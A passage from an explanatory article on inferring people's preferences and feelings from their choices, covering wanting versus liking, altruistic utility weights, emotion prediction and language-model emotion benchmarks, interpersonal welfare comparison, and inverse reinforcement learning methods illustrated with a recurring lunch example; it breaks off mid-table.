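The brain also seems to treat wanting and liking separately. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he too assumed wanting and liking always went together, until his studies of food reward in rats changed his mind. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder to get it, and that blocking dopamine has the opposite effects. Neither raising nor blocking dopamine reliably changes the reactions researchers use as signs of liking, such as a rat's facial response to a sweet taste. Addiction is the clearest case in people. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, an addict's wanting can remain extremely strong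 long after the drug has stopped giving any pleasure.

*Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, a study of heroin and cocaine, equates liking with experienced utility and wanting with decision utility. The second pairing is too simple because, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* points out, Berridge's "wanting" is an urge set off by a cue, which differs from wanting in the ordinary sense of having a goal. Mira's choices may reflect both. The smell of bread may draw her to the bakery while her goal is to eat better, and she may enjoy the two lunches equally. An observer then has to decide whether the urge is one of her wants or a fault in how she pursues them, and can't tell which from her visits to the bakery.

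Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, doubts that the separation is so deep. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he proposes that genes specify each reward only once, and that the same specification makes an animal both work for the reward and feel something on receiving it. This would be simpler to evolve than two separate specifications. But Rolls accepts that learned urges towards rewards contribute to addiction, so on his theory too, an observer should be careful about inferring that someone enjoys what they pursue.

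### Caring about other people

Mira may also choose the bakery for the baker's sake. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* represents such concern by making an agent's utility a weighted sum of everyone's welfare:

uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is person j's welfare, meaning how well life feels to j, and wᵢⱼ is how much person i cares about it. Everyone gives their own welfare a weight of 1. A completely selfish person gives everyone else 0, and a complete altruist gives everyone 1. A mother might give her partner and each of her children ½, and every stranger 1/10,000. She would then be just willing to sacrifice herself for 10,000 strangers.

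With only Mira and the baker, her utility is x_Mira + w × x_baker. Suppose an observer has somehow established that going to the bakery is worth 2 more to her than going to the salad bar, and that her custom raises the baker's welfare by 4. Very different people fit this:

| Mira | Her own gain | Her weight on the baker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves pastry, indifferent to the baker | 2 | 0 | 2 + 0 × 4 = 2 |
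| Enjoys both lunches equally, fond of the baker | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Would enjoy the salad more, very fond of the baker | −1 | 0.75 | −1 + 0.75 × 4 = 2 |

Her choices between the two lunches depend only on the sum. If she learned that the baker would sell out whether she came or not, her choice would depend on her own gain alone, so the observer could separate that from the rest of the sum. The rest is the baker's gain multiplied by the weight she gives it. A weight of 0.5 on a gain of 4 leads to the same choices as 0.25 on a gain of 8, so the observer can't tell how much she cares about the baker without an independent measure of his welfare on the same scale as hers.

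Mixing up utility and welfare matters most when a system acts for several people. If it adds up everyone's utilities, it counts the baker's welfare once for him and again, with weight w, for Mira. The *primer* gives an example in which this double counting makes a harmful purchase look beneficial. Two parents consider buying a toy that would raise their child's welfare by 10 and lower each of theirs by 9. Each parent gives the child a weight of 1 and the other parent a weight of 0, so the purchase raises each parent's utility by −9 + 10 = 1. The child gives the parents no weight, so the child's utility rises by 10. All three favour the purchase, and their total utility rises by 12, but their total welfare falls by 8.

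### Computing a feeling from wants and expectations

If choices don't reveal how an outcome feels, a system can try to predict the feeling from a model of the person. Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions come from how someone evaluates an event: whether she wanted it, expected it, caused it or could have prevented it. The same event can therefore produce opposite feelings in different people, as when a snow day delights children and dismays their working parents.

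An observer can use a person's choice to infer what she expected, and use that expectation to predict how she feels. Suppose a salad is worth 10 to Mira, a pastry 6 and no lunch 0. She goes to the salad bar instead of the bakery, but the salads have sold out. An observer who knows that she always maximises expected value can infer that she thought the chance of getting a salad was at least 60 per cent, since otherwise she would have gone for the pastry. She therefore expected at least 6 and got 0, which suggests disappointment. She would have got 6 at the bakery, which also suggests regret.

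Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a full model of this kind for a British television game called "Split or Steal". Two players promise each other to split a pot of money, and then each secretly chooses whether to split or steal. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, the thief takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model predicts a player's emotions in three steps:

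1. **Infer wants and expectations.** The model assumes that the player chooses Boltzmann-rationally and works backwards from his choice. He may want money, dislike ending up with more than his opponent, and dislike ending up with less. He may also care what the audience will conclude about each of these motives. The model infers a weight for each of the six concerns, along with how likely he thought his opponent was to split.
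2. **Compute appraisals.** Given these wants, the model calculates how good the outcome was for him, how far it differed from what he expected, and how much better or worse off he would have been had he or his opponent chosen differently. It does this for money, fairness and reputation, and ends up with 19 numbers.
3. **Translate appraisals into emotions.** A formula converts the 19 numbers into the strength of 20 emotions, including joy, envy, guilt and relief. Houlihan and colleagues fitted it to the predictions of 554 observers, who saw a player's photograph, the size of the pot and both choices.

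They then tested the model on the predictions of 1,512 other observers, who also read a short description of each player, such as a software engineer at Google or a city councillor about to run for higher office. A separate group of observers had rated what each player probably wanted and expected, and the model used those ratings as its starting point. The researchers compared it with a version that learned nothing from the player's choice and one that considered only money. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the observers. The last column shows how well each version predicted the differences between a described player and an undescribed one.

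| Version | All emotion predictions | Adjustments for the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Learns nothing from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Considers only money | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The version that ignored the player's choice did fairly well overall because how anyone would feel depends a lot on the outcome of the game. But it mostly failed to predict how one player's reaction would differ from another's, and an assistant needs to predict those differences to serve Mira rather than an average customer. The money-only version failed even on joy, because observers expected players who split and took half to be about as joyful as players who stole and took twice as much.

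These figures measure agreement with spectators. Houlihan and colleagues wanted to model how people predict emotions and did not check what any player felt. They also chose the six concerns by hand for a game with simple rules. In most real situations it is much harder to say which features of an event matter to the people in it.

### Testing language models on emotions

Language models can make such predictions about any situation described in words. How accurate the predictions seem depends largely on who decides which answer is right.

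In Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, six models took five standard tests designed for people. One question is what Alfonso is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace (the correct answer is relief). The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for the people in the original studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals for 467 human participants. But the answer keys came from experts or from theories of emotion and conflict, so a high score shows that a model's answers match the experts' judgements or the theories.

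The emotion a psychological theory predicts can differ from the one most people would name. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, generated 1,280 questions by varying what happened to a character, how the character viewed it and what the character felt. They used appraisal theory to assign answers, then asked 567 people the same questions. In stories about whether an outcome was safe and expected, the theory's emotion label matched people's answers only 41 per cent of the time. Individual participants agreed with the majority answer among the others 69 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore scored three models against the majority answer.

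By that standard, the models did about as well as people, and sometimes better. In stories about goals and control, Claude 3.5 chose the majority's emotion 62 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a typical participant. It was better than participants at inferring whether a character felt in control (87 against 73 per cent) and worse at inferring whether a character felt safe (61 against 70 per cent). Beating a typical participant is weak evidence that a model understands individuals, because a model that always gave the most conventional answer would do it too.

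Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, made the task harder by asking about two people in the same scene. In one of their 1,000 invented scenes, a door jams. The daughter inside the bedroom knows it will stay shut and feels relief, while her mother in the hallway thinks an intruder is forcing it and feels fear. A model that mixed up their beliefs would get both emotions wrong. The best of seven models, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned emotions. Two human annotators, working separately, agreed on 84 per cent of the positive emotions and 89 per cent of the negative ones. In many of its errors, GPT-5.5 confused similar feelings. It found only 20 per cent of the cases of joy and labelled far too many scenes as relief.

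The scenes were invented, so nobody had felt these emotions. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 1,000 people to describe a recent emotional event in their own lives and report what they had felt. For 500 of the stories, five other people read the text and guessed what the storyteller had felt. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both matched the storytellers' reports better than the human readers did, with average F1 scores per story of 0.64 and 0.63 against 0.56. On positive emotions the models did worse than the readers, at 0.49 and 0.56 against 0.62, although another way of averaging put Claude slightly ahead. The readers also missed a lot, which shows how much a short account leaves out.

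Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models could explain the feelings. Giving the models the storyteller's own account of what the event had meant improved their predictions of how the storyteller had appraised it. When the models used explanations they had written themselves, their scores on negative emotions fell, by 0.10 for GPT-5.2. Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with the majority by about 7 percentage points. The studies used different models and tasks, but one possible reason for the difference is that reasoning helps a model find the typical reaction, which may not be the storyteller's. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotions.

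In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven people held 200 conversations with language models and marked shifts in their mood as they talked, using a list of 20 emotion words. When eleven models tried to predict these marks, their F1 scores for exact matches were only 0.11 to 0.14. Partial credit for near misses, such as "nervous" for "jittery", raised the scores only to between 0.23 and 0.28. Models that were better at recognising emotions were not generally better at predicting which reply the person would prefer. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) similarly found that models good at perceiving emotions often failed to stay empathetic in conversation.

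The scores use different measures, so they can't be compared directly, but the models' clearest successes are on tests of what people in general would feel. Even the storytellers' reports in *CAREBench* were memories, which may be subject to the peak–end rule, so a model could match them perfectly and still be wrong about what the storytellers felt at the time.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

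Suppose the assistant now orders lunch for both Mira and the baker. Plan A gives Mira a utility of 6 and the baker 2, and plan B gives her 3 and him 4. Plan A has the higher total, 8 against 7. But if the baker's utilities are doubled, plan B wins by 11 to 10, and nothing he would ever choose has changed. Choices, even between gambles, fix a person's utility function only up to a change of scale:

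u′ = a × u + b, with a greater than 0

The constant b adds the same amount to every plan, so it doesn't affect which total is higher. The unit a can change which total is higher, but each person's choices are consistent with any unit. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins concluded that no observation could test a comparison between two people's satisfactions.

John Harsanyi, another economist, tried to find a common unit by using what philosophers now call extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. Would you rather be Mira, with her tastes, eating a pastry, or the baker, with his tastes, eating a salad? Someone who could answer every such question, including questions about gambles, would have put both people on a single scale.

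The difficulty is that two people might rank the same two lives differently. Harsanyi replied that people's preferences differ because of causes such as biology and upbringing. If the descriptions of the two lives include those causes, he argued, everyone with full information should rank them the same way. The philosopher John Broome objected that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. A monk and a merchant can both compare a monk's life, including the upbringing, with a merchant's life, including the upbringing. Each may still prefer his own, because his upbringing also shaped the preferences he uses to judge. Broome's objection seems to refute the claim that everyone must agree, though people may agree in many ordinary cases.

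Another reply is to measure experience directly. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral point, where a feeling is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, is recognisably the same for everyone, and that pain and pleasure increase with their physical causes in similar ways in different people. During colonoscopies, an observer's minute-by-minute estimates of patients' discomfort predicted their own later ratings well, with a correlation of 0.71. This is good evidence that people use pain scales in similar ways. But a shared neutral point gives only a common zero, and someone who felt everything twice as intensely could still give the same ratings. Ruling that out requires assuming that people with similar bodies and behaviour have similar feelings. Alvin Goldman defended comparisons between people's experiences on roughly this basis, arguing that people make them by simulating one another.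 The assumption is reasonable for two people with burnt hands, but weaker for people whose nervous systems differ.

A designer could also set the unit by convention, for example by scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. This doesn't require access to anyone's feelings, but it gives someone with a mild preference for pastry as much influence as someone whose worst option would cause an allergic reaction. Alternatively, the assistant could avoid comparisons and make only changes that everyone prefers. It then could not choose between plans A and B, since Mira prefers one and the baker the other.

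## Inferring wants from actions

Mira's choices can't put her utility and the baker's on one scale, but they can show how much more she values one lunch than the other, provided the observer assumes something about how she decides. If she is Boltzmann-rational, dividing the probability that she goes to the bakery by the probability that she goes to the salad bar leaves only the difference between the two values:

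P(bakery) ÷ P(salad bar) = exp(β × [Q(bakery) − Q(salad bar)])

Taking logarithms gives the gap itself:

Q(bakery) − Q(salad bar) = ln[P(bakery) ÷ P(salad bar)] ÷ β

Eight visits to the bakery and two to the alternative suggest probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 4. If β = 1, the gap between the two values is ln 4, or about 1.39. If β = 2, the gap is only about 0.69, because a more reliable chooser needs a smaller difference to favour the bakery four to one. Her choices therefore determine only the product of β and the gap. They do not fix the overall level of the values, since adding 100 to both would not change the probabilities.

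The fork is an easy case because nothing after lunch matters. In longer problems, an action's value depends on later rewards and on what the person will do to get them. An observer usually has to propose a reward function, work out what behaviour it would produce, compare that behaviour with what the person did, and adjust the function. The main methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) differ in their criterion for a good match.

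### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumes that the person acts perfectly. If the reward depends only on the state, then in every state s the person's action a* must lead to prospects at least as good as those of any alternative a:

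Σ p(s′ | s, a*) × V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Each sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the discounted total reward the person collects from s′ by continuing to act as observed. Because the transition probabilities are known, every V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Standard optimisation software can therefore find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because someone who cares about nothing can't make a mistake. Ng and Russell therefore add rules for choosing among the solutions:

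1. Prefer rewards that make the person's action beat the next best one by as much as possible, summed over all states.
2. Limit the size of the rewards, since otherwise doubling them would always improve the result.
3. Subtract a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which favours explanations with few non-zero ones.

Suppose Mira had gone to the bakery every day. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and a small penalty, the method would give the bakery 1 and the salad bar −1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0 would fit her behaviour just as well, so the strong dislike of salad comes entirely from the method's rules.

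Mira's actual record is a bigger problem, because a perfect maximiser who faces the same choice every day would visit both places only if they were equally good. The method would therefore imply that Mira has no preference, although she chose the bakery four times as often. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the original algorithms an important first step, but not very practical.

### Matching what the behaviour achieves

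Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to perform as well as a human expert, which does not require knowing what the expert wants. Their main example was driving. Both could drive, but neither could say exactly how to weigh a safe following distance against speed or a preferred lane.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. The features are written φ and their weights w. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

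μ = average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The value of the policy is then w · μ, which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. If two policies have the same totals, they are equally good whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by a distance of at most ε, and the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1, the policies' values differ by at most ε. A machine can therefore aim to match the expert's totals, as follows:

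1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this process ends after a limited number of rounds. A person can then pick a policy from the list, or the machine can mix several at random to match the expert's totals.

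In a test on a large grid, this method needed far fewer demonstrations than direct copying, which had no examples to copy in squares the demonstrator had never visited. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The program reproduced all five. For the nasty style, it gave collisions a weight of +0.234, and its car spent 13.3 per cent of the time in collision, against 11.7 per cent for the demonstrator's car. For the "nice" style, the weight on collisions was −0.077. These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng say that the method may never recover the true reward function.

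Matching totals is a doubtful goal for an assistant. If Mira's two salad lunches were mistakes, an assistant that matched her totals would repeat them. The method also mixes policies by choosing one at random at the start and keeping to it, so an assistant could order pastries for all ten days with probability 0.8 or salads for all ten days with probability 0.2. On average this matches Mira's totals exactly, although she never behaved like that.

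### The least committed explanation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove this ambiguity. Among the probability distributions over behaviour that match the observed feature totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. This adds no preference between paths beyond what the totals require. In Mira's case, the result is an independent 80/20 choice each day, which rules out the single coin flip.

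When actions have certain outcomes, as on a road map, the distribution has a simple form:

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) ÷ [sum of exp(total reward) over all paths]

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single actions. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The weights that satisfy the entropy condition are also those that make the observed paths most probable. To find them, a program repeats three steps:

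1. **Work backwards.** Starting from the destination, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to reach it from each point. Comparing these sums at a junction gives the probability of each turn.
2. **Work forwards.** Use those probabilities to calculate how often the model expects the traveller to encounter each feature.
3. **Adjust.** Raise the weight of every feature that the real travellers encountered more often than this, and lower the weight of every feature they encountered less often.

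In Mira's case, each lunch is a feature with a weight that starts at 0. The model predicts a 50/50 split, but she chose the bakery 80 per cent of the time, so the first adjustment raises the bakery's weight by 0.3 and lowers the salad bar's by 0.3. The gap between the weights is now 0.6, and the model predicts that she will choose the bakery 65 per cent of the time. The adjustments shrink as the prediction improves, and stop when the gap reaches 1.39, the same answer as before.

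When outcomes depend partly on luck, the 2008 method is only an approximation. Rawat and Rust explain that it counts randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices, which biases it towards risk-seeking behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the choices.

They first tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over twelve weeks, 25 drivers covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and destination of each trip.

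| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin over other routes | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

On average, the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of a trip's distance, though Rawat and Rust describe this as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths. It predicted at least nine-tenths of the route on only about half the trips. It also performed only slightly better than a method based on the choice at each junction.

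Ziebart and colleagues compare those two models using three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one road is route 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 divide. A driver who chooses at each junction in proportion to exp(value) takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the first result a fault because they think routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. They also note that the first model's probabilities change on the return trip. But if routes 1 and 2 differed only in which side of a small square they followed, a driver might well treat them as a single option. Which model fits better depends on how people plan, and the rewards an observer infers from the same trips will depend on which model the observer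 assumes.

### Keeping every candidate open

The methods so far return one reward function, however weak the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), return a probability for every candidate instead. The observer starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions:

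P(r | actions) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁ | s₁, r) × P(a₂ | s₂, r) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer finally scales the results to add up to 1. The observer gets the probability of each action from the Boltzmann formula, using values computed as if the person will act perfectly from the next step on.

Suppose the assistant considers five possible gaps between Mira's two lunches, all equally plausible at first, and assumes β = 1. Her ten choices change the probabilities as follows:

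| How much better the bakery is | Chance she picks it each day | Probability before | Probability after ten lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the salad bar is better) | 27% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 7% |
| 1 | 73% | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 88% | 20% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% | 11% |

The assistant can be nearly sure that she doesn't prefer the salad bar, at least among these five possibilities, but it has little idea how strongly she prefers the bakery. Russell's proposal relies on this kind of uncertainty. The result also depends on the prior. If the assistant had initially thought a gap of 0 was ten times as likely as each of the others, its final probability for a gap of 0 would be 44 per cent instead of 7.

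Methods without an explicit prior may contain a hidden one. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's widest-margin answer is the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are close to zero. An engineer who chooses that method makes the same assumption, perhaps without realising it.

The Bayesian approach takes a lot of computation. With many states, there are too many candidate reward functions to list, so the original algorithm, PolicyWalk, explores them by random steps. At each step it proposes a slightly different reward function, works out the best plan for it, and accepts or rejects it according to how well it explains the actions. The repeated planning is slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, which takes its random steps among Q-values instead. It then finds the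 reward by subtracting the discounted future value from Q, which is much easier than calculating Q from the reward.

### What economists make of the same formula

Economists developed their own version of this inference in the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Their person never errs but has reasons the observer can't see, so option a is worth Q(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for hidden circumstances such as rain or a craving. If each ε follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, with scale σ and an average of zero, Rawat and Rust show that the choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. The average value of facing the choice, before the hidden circumstances are known, is:

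V = σ × ln[sum of exp(Q(a) ÷ σ) over all available actions]

The corrected maximum entropy method gives the same choice probabilities and the same V. In this method, V is the average Q plus σ times the entropy of the choice.

If σ = 1 and the salad bar is worth 0 to Mira, the bakery is worth 1.39. The formula gives V = ln(4 + 1) = 1.61. Her average Q is 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, and the entropy of an 80/20 choice is 0.50, which also add up to 1.61. In machine learning, the 0.50 is a bonus for unpredictability, while in economics it is Mira's average gain from choosing the lunch that suits her that day. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would value unpredictability for its own sake.

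The interpretation makes no difference to predictions of her ordinary lunches, but it matters to an assistant that is thinking of ordering from the bakery every day:

| Why she sometimes has salad | Her average value per day now | If the assistant always orders from the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| She makes mistakes | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| She has reasons nobody recorded | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The standing order improves her lunches if the salads are mistakes, but makes her lunches worse if she had reasons for choosing them. Both rows fit her ten choices equally well, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as her answer when asked.

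Economists also have a shortcut that avoids solving the planning problem repeatedly. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that a researcher can estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data, then take the logarithm of their ratio to get differences in value, much as in Mira's case. Machine-learning researchers mostly want rewards for training a machine, whereas economists want to predict what people would do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Past data varied too little for researchers to measure the effect of a lower tax directly. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax, then simulated their choices under others. They found that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

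Such studies usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. This assumption would be false for Mira, who hasn't heard that the bakery sells salads.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

Cognitive scientists use the same kind of inference, which they call inverse planning, to explain how people understand one another. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this idea with animations of a figure that moved around obstacles towards one of several goals. Participants judged which goal the figure was pursuing, and models based on the assumption that it moved roughly rationally reproduced their judgements well.

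In that study the figure could see everything relevant. Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) added false and uncertain beliefs, using a story about food trucks. A student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

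Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears anywhere in the scene. A method that assumed he knew where every truck was could make no sense of the detour. To explain it, the model treats the student as solving a partially observable problem, and assigns probabilities to combinations of beliefs and wants:

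P(beliefs, wants | walk) ∝ P(walk | beliefs, wants) × P(beliefs, wants)

A simplified calculation shows why the observer has to infer the student's preferences and beliefs together. Suppose the detour reduces the value of the student's trip by 2 units, the Mexican truck would be worth g more to him than the Korean one, and he thinks the chance of finding it is p. The detour is worthwhile if p × g is more than 2. If g is 4, he must have thought p was above 1/2, but if g is 20, any p above 1/10 would have been enough. A mild preference with high hopes and a strong preference with low hopes therefore lead to the same walk. His return to the Korean truck also shows that he prefers it to the Lebanese one.

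Baker and colleagues varied where the trucks were and where the student walked, and asked participants to rate how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find. The model's inferences correlated strongly with these ratings, more strongly for wants than for beliefs. They also matched the ratings better than those of a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were. Like the model of emotions on "Split or Steal", this model was compared with spectators' judgements, which is good evidence about how people interpret one another, but people and the model could share the same mistakes.

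Other models in this tradition separate how much a person values an outcome from how hard it is to get, because she may pass up something she likes when it is too far away. A neural network called ToMnet (2018) instead learns from many agents' past behaviour to predict what a new agent will do, without recovering a reward function. This may be enough for prediction, but an assistant that acts on someone's behalf must also identify which outcomes that person would consider good.

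### Routes on Google Maps

In the largest published application of IRL, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred what travellers want in a route from 110 million training trips, without using any of these methods for modelling beliefs. Their model of the road network has about 200 million states, and its largest reward function has 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every link in the network. Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

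To make this feasible, Barnes and colleagues combined the earlier methods. Comparing all possible routes is accurate but slow, whereas finding the single best route is fast but works poorly when behaviour is imperfect. Their algorithm considers all the options for a set number of steps and assumes the best route after that. With unlimited steps it is the maximum entropy method, and with one step it matches Bayesian IRL's model of how agents choose. Using ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. They suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, weighing up nearby options and approximating the rest.

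A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route exactly. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative improvement of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers it rose by about 24 per cent, though only in a smaller set of cities, because worldwide data were not available. The often-quoted 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality" is therefore an improvement in predicting the routes travellers took.

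Most of the gain came from IRL in general and from the very detailed reward function. The new algorithm beat the next best IRL method by only about 0.2 percentage points. In the test cities, a simple reward function with the new algorithm matched 45.5 per cent of driving routes, and one with a separate parameter for every link matched 49.3 per cent.

Some of those parameters have nothing to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their behaviour by giving that stretch a large positive reward. This improved the directions, but anyone who read the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like that stretch of road. More generally, a flexible enough reward function will compensate for errors in the rest of the model. Barnes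 and colleagues acknowledge that the model will also learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' real preferences, because not every recorded route was a good one. The trips also came from people who were using navigation at the time, so some of their choices may reflect the app's earlier advice.

Route-finding suits IRL unusually well. The map lists nearly all the states and actions, a turn almost always leads where the map shows, and each trip has a known destination. Many of the features that matter, such as distance and expected travel time, are already recorded. The learned rewards are attached to roads rather than trips, so the system can reuse them for any destination. Success is also easy to measure if it means matching the routes people take. Rawat and Rust say a study of Shanghai taxis succeeded for similar reasons, because the roads were predictable and the researchers did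 not try to forecast behaviour under new conditions.

Mira's lunches lack most of these advantages. The assistant has no list of the features she cares about, and it doesn't know whether she wants bread, a short queue or a chat with the baker. Features that tend to occur together are especially hard to separate. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn how much weight simulated travellers gave to each of several values, and found this harder because the values were correlated. The Google system also learns what travellers in a region tend to prefer, and pooling millions of trips makes up for how little each one reveals. An assistant that pooled lunches this way would learn what people near the fork usually eat, which may not be what Mira wants.

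## What perfect data leave open when the way of deciding is known

If the assistant could watch Mira at the fork for long enough, it would learn the probability of each of her choices to any precision. Even if it also knew her planner, including β, her reward function might still not be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would not single out one reward function. Some of the remaining ambiguity would never affect her choices. The rest can lead an assistant to do the opposite of what she wants when her circumstances change.

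### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two kinds of ambiguity for an agent who always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. They count two reward functions as equivalent if both make the same policies optimal in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. This happens exactly when the two differ only by a change of scale and a constant, the same freedom that choices leave in a utility function. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. The constant is like a background income that the agent gets whatever she does. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 at every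 step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, to the value of every policy. (This assumes that the rewards never stop. In a task that Mira could end early, an extra 1 per step would give her a reason to dawdle.)

If Mira is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, perfect data also determine the scale of her rewards, because doubling them all would make her choose the better lunch more reliably.

The harmful kind, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions explain the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Watching the agent in several environments can reduce it. But if the agent is a perfect maximiser, no experiments can rule out a constant reward, for the same reason that a reward of zero always satisfied Ng and Russell's inequalities. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would misread some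 agents who do have wants, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to be right only about agents who aren't indifferent. This difficulty disappears if Mira is Boltzmann-rational, because she would then split her lunches evenly if she didn't care.

### One missing number for every state

As the calculation at the fork showed, the odds of a Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend only on how much better one action is than another in the same state. Unlimited data determine these differences exactly, but not the overall level of the actions' values in each state.

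With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the observer has |S| × |A| rewards to find. The choice probabilities in a state add up to 1, so each state supplies only |A| − 1 independent numbers, one fewer than its number of rewards. If the person's beliefs about transitions and her discount factor are also unknown, there are another |S| × |A| × (|S| − 1) + 1 unknowns. Even with two states and two actions, the observer would then have to find nine unknowns from two numbers.

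Suppose Mira is always either on the street outside the bakery or in its queue. On the street she can walk on or join the queue. In the queue she can buy a pastry or give up, and either puts her back on the street. Her discount factor is 0.9 and her β is 1. Here are two reward functions for her, with the values that follow from them:

| Where she is and what she does | First reward | First value (Q) | Second reward | Second value (Q) |
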